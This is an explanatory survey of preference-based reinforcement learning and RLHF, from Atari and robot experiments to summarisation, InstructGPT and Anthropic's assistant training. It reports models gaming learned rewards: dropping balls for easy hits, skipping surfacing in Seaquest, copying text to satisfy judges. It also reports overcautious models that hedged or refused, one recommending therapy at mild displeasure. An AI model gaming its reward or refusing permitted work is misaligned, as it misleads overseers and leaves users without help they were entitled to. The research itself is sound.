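Recent work often combines the choice of questions with the choice of what the agent explores. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips whose movements are easy to tell apart and steers the agent towards the kinds of states people prefer. Its experiments include four tasks on real robots. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose comparisons in batches, so that several people can answer at once. It reports that a small number of comparisons gave results competitive with training on the true reward.

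In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict the results of different actions. While feedback is available, the agent takes the first action of the predicted trajectory with the highest score. The score is the predicted reward plus several bonuses for uncertainty, so the agent tries behaviour with a high predicted reward or high uncertainty. When choosing questions, the program also prioritises clips that have both. This partly addresses the weakness of choosing by disagreement alone, since an agent is more likely to return to behaviour with a high predicted reward.

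On ten robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels, the method's success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 76.1 percent. The average was 62.6 percent for a version with neither the uncertainty bonuses nor the new way of choosing questions, and about 61 percent for two earlier methods. Removing only the new way of choosing questions lowered the average to 69.3 percent. On the door-opening task, choosing questions by entropy produced an average success rate of 0.1 percent.

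Because these figures are averages over training, they mainly show that the agent learned sooner. Nabail and colleagues used the same numbers of comparisons as earlier studies in their main experiments, so the method mostly reduced the experience the robot needed rather than the judge's time. In two tasks they used fewer comparisons, and they report that the method still worked well.

A different way to need fewer answers is to start from a reward function that somebody has already written. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons to learn a correction:

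reward = written reward + correction

In each round, the agent trains on the current sum. The judge then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which might be an older controller or a simple set of rules. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the program tries to leave the reward unchanged. If the ranking is wrong, the program could raise the better trajectory's reward or lower the worse one's, and it favours lowering. This suits written rewards that overvalue something, as the CoastRunners reward did with hitting targets.

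Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method with synthetic labels on tasks that other researchers had designed to make agents exploit a faulty reward. It needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch, even when the written reward had led to very poor behaviour. But someone has to write a first version of the reward function, which is difficult for tasks like scrambling an egg.

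## What the first experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues tested whether human comparisons can replace a written reward, using eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task already had a written reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance.

### Keeping the goal hidden

Atari games show the score on the screen, so the researchers covered it with a black patch. In Enduro they also covered the speedometer, and in BeamRider the count of enemy ships. They usually replaced episode endings that could reveal the goal with a penalty. For example, a robot that fell over lost reward instead of starting again, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons. The researchers also dropped the robot tasks' usual penalty for large torques, because a person watching a clip can't see torques.

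Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of good behaviour and then compared clips one to two seconds long. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. For the Walker, a two-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to break ties by its height. Because the instructions were so specific, the experiments tested whether comparisons can convey a known goal to an agent, not whether people can work out what they want by comparing clips.

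The researchers trained agents on three kinds of reward:

- the true reward
- a reward model fitted to synthetic labels
- a reward model fitted to human answers

A gap between the results for the true reward and synthetic labels shows what the agent loses by learning from a limited number of comparisons, while a gap between synthetic and human labels shows the effect of judges who make mistakes or want something slightly different from the true reward. The results for the true reward and synthetic labels are averages over five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, but each result for human labels comes from a single run. Training on a learned reward also tended to be less stable than training on the true one, so a small difference between human and synthetic labels could be due to chance.

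### Simulated robots

In five of the eight robot tasks, the agent had to move a body to the right. In two it had to balance pendulums, and in one it had to reach a target with an arm. On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 synthetic labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives some reward to any behaviour that usually comes before success, so the agent gets useful signals earlier. The conference version adds that the difference may also come from changes in the relative size of the rewards or from the bonus for unpredictable actions. Christiano and colleagues do not say which mattered most.

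The researchers also collected 700 human answers per task. Depending on the task, these were as effective as 350 to 700 synthetic answers. One of the authors, rather than a contractor, judged two of the tasks because time was short.

Human answers worked much better than synthetic ones for the Ant, a four-legged robot. The contractors had instructions to prefer an upright robot, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Some of the improvement therefore came from the instructions.

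### Atari games

The Atari games were harder. The table combines the 2017 paper's comparison to the true reward with rounded scores from synthetic labels, which Ibarz and colleagues later listed for six of the seven games.

| Game | Score with 3,300 labels | Score with 5,500 labels | Compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | equal or close |
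| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | close in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | clearly worse |
| Space Invaders | – | – | clearly worse, but often passed the first level |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | both struggled |

On Atari, 5,500 human answers often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes, disagreements between contractors who worked on the same run, and the uneven timing of the answers.

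In Qbert, the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, and must avoid enemies and the edge. When trained with human answers, the agent never learned to finish the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

In Enduro, an agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm. The true reward gives points for passing other cars, but an agent that drives at random hardly ever passes one, so it has little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which helped the agent learn to do it. The agent did about as well as those that other researchers had trained on the true reward with a different algorithm, DQN.

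When Ibarz and colleagues switched to DQN, the Enduro score with synthetic labels alone rose from 0 to between 1,400 and 1,600, so part of the difficulty in Enduro came from the learning algorithm. The same switch cut the BeamRider score from 10,000 to between 3,000 and 4,000. An Atari score depends on both the reward model and the learning algorithm, so a poor score doesn't show which of them failed.

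### Goals without a score

The researchers also taught three behaviours that had no reward function. Besides the backflip, they trained the Half-Cheetah robot to move forward on one leg, which took 800 comparisons and less than an hour. They also trained an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly level for much of each episode, although changes in the background confused it.

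These behaviours are closest to the method's purpose, but the evidence for them is the weakest. There was no score to check them against, only videos. The researchers also gave all the feedback themselves and, unlike contractors, knew how the reward model worked and could adapt their answers to it.

The published versions differ on how little feedback the experiments required. The summary on the conference's website gives about 0.1 percent of the agent's experience (Christiano and colleagues), while the preprint and the proceedings give less than 1 percent. The larger figure fits the experimental settings better. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent of a 50-million-step run. For the car that stayed level with traffic, 1,300 pairs make up at least 1.6 percent of 4 million frames, more than either published figure.

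The estimate of $36 for labour and $25 for computing covers only a single Atari run, which took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

### Testing the parts of the method

The researchers removed one part of the method at a time to see how much each part mattered. They used synthetic labels for all these tests, which limits what we can learn from them about people.

Comparisons worked better than scores on the robot tasks, even though the scores in that test were the clips' exact total rewards. A person's scores would be less reliable, so the test probably understates the advantage of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but they give no measurements of this.

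The test of clips against single frames has a similar bias, because a program with access to the true reward can evaluate a frame as easily as a clip, while a person needs some context. The researchers tested single frames only on the robot tasks, because the Atari reward model needs four consecutive observations as input.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons don't help much if the agent never does anything worth preferring, so Ibarz and colleagues combined them with demonstrations. They dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games in which random play rarely makes progress.

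An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, which at normal speed amounts to between 12 and 84 minutes of play. Training then had three stages:

1. The agent learned to imitate the expert.
2. A judge compared clips of the imitating agent, and a program fitted a reward model to the answers.
3. The agent trained on the reward model while the judge compared clips of its latest behaviour. It also kept learning from the demonstrations.

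In some runs, the program also produced comparisons without a judge. It paired each clip in the initial pairs with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as better, so 500 initial pairs yielded 1,000 extra comparisons. The largest budget was 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work at the researchers' estimate of 750 per hour.

Ibarz and colleagues say in their summary that their agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, although their detailed results name only Private Eye as an exception. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress without demonstrations. In Qbert, agents did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, made a significant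 difference.

The table shows average scores with 6,800 synthetic labels, demonstrations and the extra comparisons. The last column shows the scores of agents that had the same demonstrations but trained on the true reward.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
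| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did better than those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. The learned reward was at a disadvantage, since the other agents received the true reward at every step, while the human judge saw less than 1 percent of the steps. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro, but this only means that the agents beat their expert, who lost at Pong by an average of 8 points. In Enduro, the demonstrations hindered the agent.

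The worst result, in Seaquest, was partly a side effect of removing episode endings to hide the goal from the agent. The player's submarine has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to do this. Without episode endings, running out of air led to only a small penalty, and the agent more than made up for it by spending the extra time shooting.

### When human guidance backfires

Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors judge clips in place of the program. In most games this made little difference. Human labels led to better results than the program's synthetic labels only in BeamRider, and to clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. As in 2017, each reward model fitted to human answers had only one run.

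In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent sometimes dropped the ball because it could then get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished the agent for dying, which the game's own scoring does not penalise, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These answers created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

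This kind of guidance helped the Ant and the Enduro driver, but it can backfire by creating a positive reward cycle, as with the virtual dog that paced back and forth for treats. A judge who sees clips of less than two seconds can't easily tell when this will happen.

In tests with synthetic labels, labeling error rates of 5 to 10 percent, similar to those of the human contractors, had little effect in most games. Montezuma's Revenge was the main exception.

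### Simulating imperfect judges

Many experiments with human judges would be slow and expensive, so most of the detailed findings from 2017 and 2018 rest on synthetic labels. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced simulated judges, each imperfect in one way, to make synthetic labels more realistic.

| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | picks the clip with more true reward |
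| Noisy | follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often gets close calls wrong |
| Careless | gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time |
| Short-sighted | gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |
| Skipping | gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Tying | declares a tie if the clips are close |

For the short-sighted judge, a step ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as the last one.

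The researchers tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying judges, but often poorly with the noisy and careless ones. On the four-legged robot, allowing ties and skipped questions worked better than forcing a choice every time. This supports the 2017 decision to let contractors answer "tie" or "can't tell".

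The results for the careless judge seem to conflict with those on Atari, where a similar error rate did little harm. One possible reason is that Ibarz and colleagues designed their reward model to allow for random answers. But Lee and colleagues tried a related correction, which trains the model towards slightly less certain answers, and it didn't help. The tasks and learning algorithms also differed, so the cause remains unclear.

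B-Pref also tested asking more questions early in training. With a perfect judge and the same total number of questions, this did not work much better than asking at a constant rate.

Each simulated judge still had access to the true reward, so none made the contractors' mistake of confusing hitting the ball with winning the game. The tasks were also easier because the robots received direct readings of their own position and movement instead of camera images, and because the true reward gave frequent feedback.

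Experiments with real people remain small. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 questions about a simulated robot arm that had to open a window. PEBBLE did poorly with so few answers, while a method that added the learned reward to a rough hand-written one learned faster and succeeded more often. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference, so the volunteers weren't judging entirely on their own.

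### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

A simulated robot can fall without breaking anything and can practise faster than real time. The kind of learning algorithm used in 2017 needs too much experience to be practical on a physical robot, so recent work usually starts with demonstrations or training in simulation, then uses human preferences to improve the result.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test, in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They used a robot arm for four tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, moving toast onto a plate with a spatula, and setting a table. They argue that asking a judge which attempt is better overall doesn't work well for such tasks. For example, a judge has no clear way to choose between an attempt where the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and one where it drops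 the toast from the spatula.

Their judges instead compared two full attempts on several criteria, such as speed, hygiene or the quality of a fold. For the toast, the judges named the criteria themselves and came up with 41 different labels. The reward model takes a criterion's name as input and is fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss for each criterion. The policy then learns which behaviour goes with which scores, so a user can later ask for high-scoring behaviour.

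Torne and colleagues ran each method 20 times per task. Judging by separate criteria raised the average success rate by 38 percentage points over the next best method, so its lead over a single overall comparison was at least that large. For the toast task, the judges gave about 1,480 answers on 295 pairs, and the researchers collected 1,492 overall comparisons for the rival method, so the gap wasn't simply due to more answers. Each answer on a separate criterion also took less time, because the judge could give several after watching one pair of videos.

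Their simulated results are less clear-cut. In a task about placing two objects in the right boxes in the right order, the success rates were as follows:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 4% |
| Training on success and failure | 17% |
| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 73% |
| Overall comparisons, same number of answers | 79% |
| Separate criteria | 84% |

Ordinary comparisons already brought most of the improvement here, and the last two results are within each other's margin of error. The way the policy learned from the reward also mattered a lot. With the same kind of reward model but a training method that instead averaged the criteria into one number, the success rate was only 18 percent.

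The researchers repeated the cycle of attempts, judgements and training, and the judges' attention shifted as the robot improved. With the shorts, they first looked at whether each fold happened at all, and later at wrinkles and alignment. A practical reason to collect feedback at intervals is that it can reflect these shifts without anyone revising the list of criteria by hand.

Other tests on physical robots are much smaller. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person made only 5 comparisons for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. The training data also included 50 demonstrations per task, half of them failures, and thousands of pairs that a program had labelled. The resulting policies did better than policies trained by imitation or on the human comparisons alone, but over only ten trials per task.

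*PrefO2O* (2026) transfers preferences from elsewhere instead of using human feedback on the new task. After training in simulation, a physical robot arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. An earlier method succeeded in 2 and 1, respectively. With so few trials, 7 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

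Some systems combine preferences with direct human control. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a person can take over the robot arm during training. Adding preferences raised the average success rate on five tasks from 58.0 to 82.5 percent and cut training time from 81 minutes to 63. The person still controlled the arm for about a third of its steps, so the success rate doesn't show what preferences could achieve alone.

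Preferences may be most useful when a robot can already do a job but does it badly. *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) applies them to a robot that peels fruit and vegetables. A good peel is thin and continuous and leaves the flesh intact. A person can see these qualities at a glance, but a simple test of success would miss them.

Much of the growth in robot reward models comes from automatically generated comparisons. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recorded attempts from 21 kinds of robot. Their program ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, an attempt at the requested task above an attempt at a different one, and a video played forwards above one that partly runs in reverse. They report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternatives in several uses on real robots. These comparisons teach the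 model to recognise whether a robot is accomplishing its task, but they don't cover finer preferences such as how carefully it puts down a plate.

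## How the method came to train language models

A good summary is easier to recognise than to define. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, so it undervalues good summaries that use different words. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with human judges. The two agreed about 57 percent of the time on summaries from an ordinary language model, but after the model was trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

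A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This *pretraining* teaches it to write fluently, but not to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a hand-picked example. The researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 to write a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which is a plausible way to continue a text that begins with one.

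### One reward per answer

The vocabulary of robots and games carries over to text with a few changes.

| Robot or game | Language model |
|---|---|
| Observation | the prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | the next token |
| Clip shown to the judge | a whole answer |
| Reward at every step | one reward at the end of the answer |

The reward model takes the prompt and the answer and outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula uses that number directly, rather than a sum of rewards over steps. Because each answer receives exactly one reward, adding a constant to every reward no longer changes which policy is best.

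Judges still can't see the consequences of an answer. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked them to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because the judges had to speculate too much about how people would use the text.

### The three stages

The standard recipe has the same order that Ibarz and colleagues used when they added demonstrations to Atari training.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model learns to predict them. The result is the *reference policy*.
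2. **Reward model.** The model writes several answers to each prompt, and judges pick the best or rank them. A program then fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a number, so it can already process text.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which keeps each update to the policy small.

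Developers can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the last two stages.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

The third stage doesn't maximise the reward alone. It maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single answer y to a prompt x, this amounts to training on the reward

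r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm over the policy's answers.

Suppose a user asks what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, and the model has only two possible answers. Answer A, that the pumpkin breaks apart, has a score of 1. Answer B, that nobody can predict the outcome, has a score of 2 because the judges favoured caution. The reference policy gives A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. If training has brought both to 50 percent and β is 0.5, the penalised rewards are

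A: 1 − 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) = 1.29

B: 2 − 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.20

B's score is higher, but the policy now gives B five times as often as the reference policy does, and the penalty for this outweighs the difference in score. Further training therefore makes A slightly more common, until the two penalised rewards are equal.

| Share of answer B | Average score | KL divergence | Objective at β = 0.5 |
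|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference policy) | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 45% (best) | 1.45 | 0.41 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.85 |

In general, the best policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 1, B's share would be 23 percent, and with β = 0.1 it would be more than 99.9 percent.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model has learned to score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone. Without the penalty, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", which scored highly.

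The penalty works the same way whether the reward model is right or wrong. If nobody could in fact predict what happens to the pumpkin, the penalty would hold back the better answer just as much.

### Judges who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable weights of the network, for four tasks. In two of them, the model continued passages from books, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised either Reddit posts or news articles. Freelance workers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four texts at a time, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options.

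In an earlier version of the study, judges gave ratings from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted as the model changed, much like people's feedback to the virtual dogs, and two good judges could use the scale quite differently.

The style tasks needed little feedback. With 5,000 judgements, the trained model's continuations beat the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description, and 20,000 judgements brought no clear improvement. These tasks had no separate stage of training on human demonstrations. The KL penalty was part of the goal here, since the judges looked only at style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

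The researchers collected 60,000 judgements for each summarization task, and the models learned to copy sentences from the source. In summaries of Reddit posts, 71 percent of the sentences were copied, and in summaries of news articles, 98 percent were. Judges nevertheless preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news. They liked summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of the source even more.

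The advantage of copying is accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves. For Reddit, 26 of the copied summaries were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased more freely. The instructions told judges to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so the models may have learned to copy because it was the easiest way to satisfy the judges.

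Ziegler and colleagues don't think this explains why judges preferred copied text to human summaries. They suspect that some judges mainly checked for copying because that check is quick. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 61 percent of the time but with the hired judges only 38 percent, compared with 25 percent for random choices. The method had worked by the judges' standards, and the researchers discovered that it had learned the wrong thing only by reading the summaries themselves.

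A more drastic failure occurred when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model trained towards whatever judges liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The judges had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest giving every judge a way to stop the training, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt an assembly line.

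### Large batches and trained judges

Researchers collected human judgements throughout the training of the 2019 summarisation models and refitted the reward model 19 times. Judges preferred these models' summaries about two thirds of the time over those of a model trained on 60,000 judgements of only the original model's text. Collecting judgements throughout training made no difference on the style tasks.

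Ziegler and colleagues still decided against collecting judgements continuously, because a fault in any part stopped the whole system and because the program had often trained on a careless judge's answers before anyone noticed. They recommended collecting a large batch of judgements, fitting the reward model, training the policy with that reward model frozen, and then collecting the next batch.

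Stiennon and colleagues followed this plan. They again used Reddit posts, with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. They also managed the judges much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback on their work. The judges agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because choosing between two summaries gives 50 percent agreement by chance, but the gap between judges and researchers had closed.

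Judges preferred the summaries of the smaller model trained on feedback to those written by Reddit users 61 percent of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The users wrote for other readers of the site, so the comparison is with casual writing rather than professional work. When judges rated summaries from 1 to 7, the larger model trained on feedback received the top rating 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a supervised model of the same size.

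Part of the improvement came from length, since judges tended to prefer longer summaries and the trained models wrote them. Adjusting for length removes about a third of the gap between the two larger models, although judges still preferred the trained model's summaries to the users' about 65 percent of the time. The reward model was even more biased toward length. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, human judges chose the improved version 76 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

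The reward model captured some of a summary's meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the correct version higher 97 percent of the time. But its scores were reliable only up to a point, and optimizing the policy too strongly for them eventually made the summaries worse.

The study's judges spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. The researchers couldn't afford to have people spend as long writing good summaries for a model to imitate, so the results don't show that comparing summaries was the better use of the time.

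### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the three stages from summaries to the wider range of tasks that users gave OpenAI's models, including writing stories, listing ideas and answering factual questions. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

OpenAI chose about 40 contractors with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive or harmful text. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the first stage and ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for the second. Reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts, without human judgements.

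For each prompt, a judge ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. The comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, and when they were shuffled with those from other prompts, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Training on all comparisons from a prompt together prevented the overfitting and saved computation, because the network processed each answer only once.

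Judges preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the models were the same size, judges preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. The prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar for prompts that users had sent to GPT-3.

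People preferred the small model's answers because it did what they had asked, which doesn't mean that it knew more. Not all of this improvement came from reinforcement learning. GPT-3 alone did worst, followed by GPT-3 with examples, then the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after all three stages did best.

InstructGPT also made up fewer facts. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it added something 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It wrote about 25 percent fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. During training, the judges had put helpfulness to the user ahead of other criteria, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to put truthfulness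 and harmlessness first.

InstructGPT hedged too much, a new fault that the researchers suspect came from telling judges to reward answers for admitting uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, although it listed complete destruction among the possibilities.

Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an *alignment tax*. Their remedy was a third term in the objective:

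expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref) + γ × E[ln π(text)]

The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text from its pretraining data, and γ sets the term's weight. Adding this term reduced the performance losses on every test, though not always to zero. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β worked less well and lowered the reward more. One reason may be that the penalty compares the two policies only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

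All of this took far less computing than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used about 1.6 percent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues specify whose preferences InstructGPT learned. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. For most comparisons, the researchers collected only one contractor's opinion. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and OpenAI's customers determined which questions came up. Judges who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT, so the model had not merely learned the habits of the 40 contractors. But these judges came from the same vendors, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people from other backgrounds would prefer.

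### Weekly updates and two goals

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to hold conversations (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They used no human demonstrations. Their reference policy was a model trained to respond as if its prompt began with examples of a good assistant at work.

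Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between two answers at each turn. Anthropic's researchers gave them little guidance and let them decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that many varied judgements would be as useful as fewer, carefully checked ones. The drawback was that the workers and the researchers chose the same answer only about 63 percent of the time.

The data came in three parts. The second used *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several answers, usually 16, and a reward model selects the best.

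| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

The last part took about five weeks. The researchers trained the best model they could, had crowdworkers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the combined data. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so they used several versions at once to give the crowdworkers a wider range of answers to judge.

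To find out whether the newer data helped, they trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using data only from the reference policy and the other using equal parts from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence for collecting judgements on better answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of rejection sampling, since each supplied a third of the data. Better answers were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model agreed with judges on 74 percent of the earliest comparisons and 67 percent of the latest.

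The KL penalty had almost no effect, and Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have left it out. They set its coefficient, β, to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually smaller than 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 moves the predicted preference from 50 to 52.5 percent. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

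To collect data on harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers. Harmlessness conflicted with helpfulness, and a reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at predicting judgements about the other. Training on both kinds of data worked better, but some early policies became so cautious that they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Because refusing is easy to learn and hard to improve on, training had optimised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little.

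The design of the questions made this worse. In the harmlessness conversations, workers picked the *more* harmful answer, and the conversation continued from there. This was a good way to find weaknesses, but it left the reward model with few examples of thoughtful responses to dangerous requests, such as explaining the problem and trying to change the user's mind. The researchers partly corrected the balance by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They recommend that others ask for the best answer instead.

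They found no alignment tax in their larger models. Those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on most standard tests after RLHF, while the small ones did worse.

### What changed after 2017

The biggest change was the starting point. The agents of 2017 began by moving at random, but a pretrained language model already gives a good answer some of the time. Training can make such answers more common. Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that much of RLHF only selects among things the model could already do, but they do not settle the question.

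Human judgements now came in large batches, and the reward model stayed frozen between batches. In Atari, frozen reward models led to some of the worst failures. With language models, the KL penalty and the next batch of comparisons both limit such failures, but studies relied on them to different degrees. The InstructGPT team took most of its comparisons from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, so it depended little on fresh feedback. The Anthropic team relied on new comparisons and hardly at all on the penalty.

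The Atari contractors had read a short description of the task, but the InstructGPT contractors needed pages of guidance on matters such as what to do when a user asks for something harmful. The people who write such guidelines specify part of the goal by hand, in ordinary language rather than a formula.

Helpfulness and honesty also have no hidden score to check a model against. In Breakout, researchers could see from the game's points that a policy had learned to let the ball drop. For an essay or a piece of advice, they mostly measure success by asking more judges. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because a good result may show only that the model has learned their quirks. Honesty is especially hard to check this way. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers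 with web links that didn't work.

### Safety research or product development

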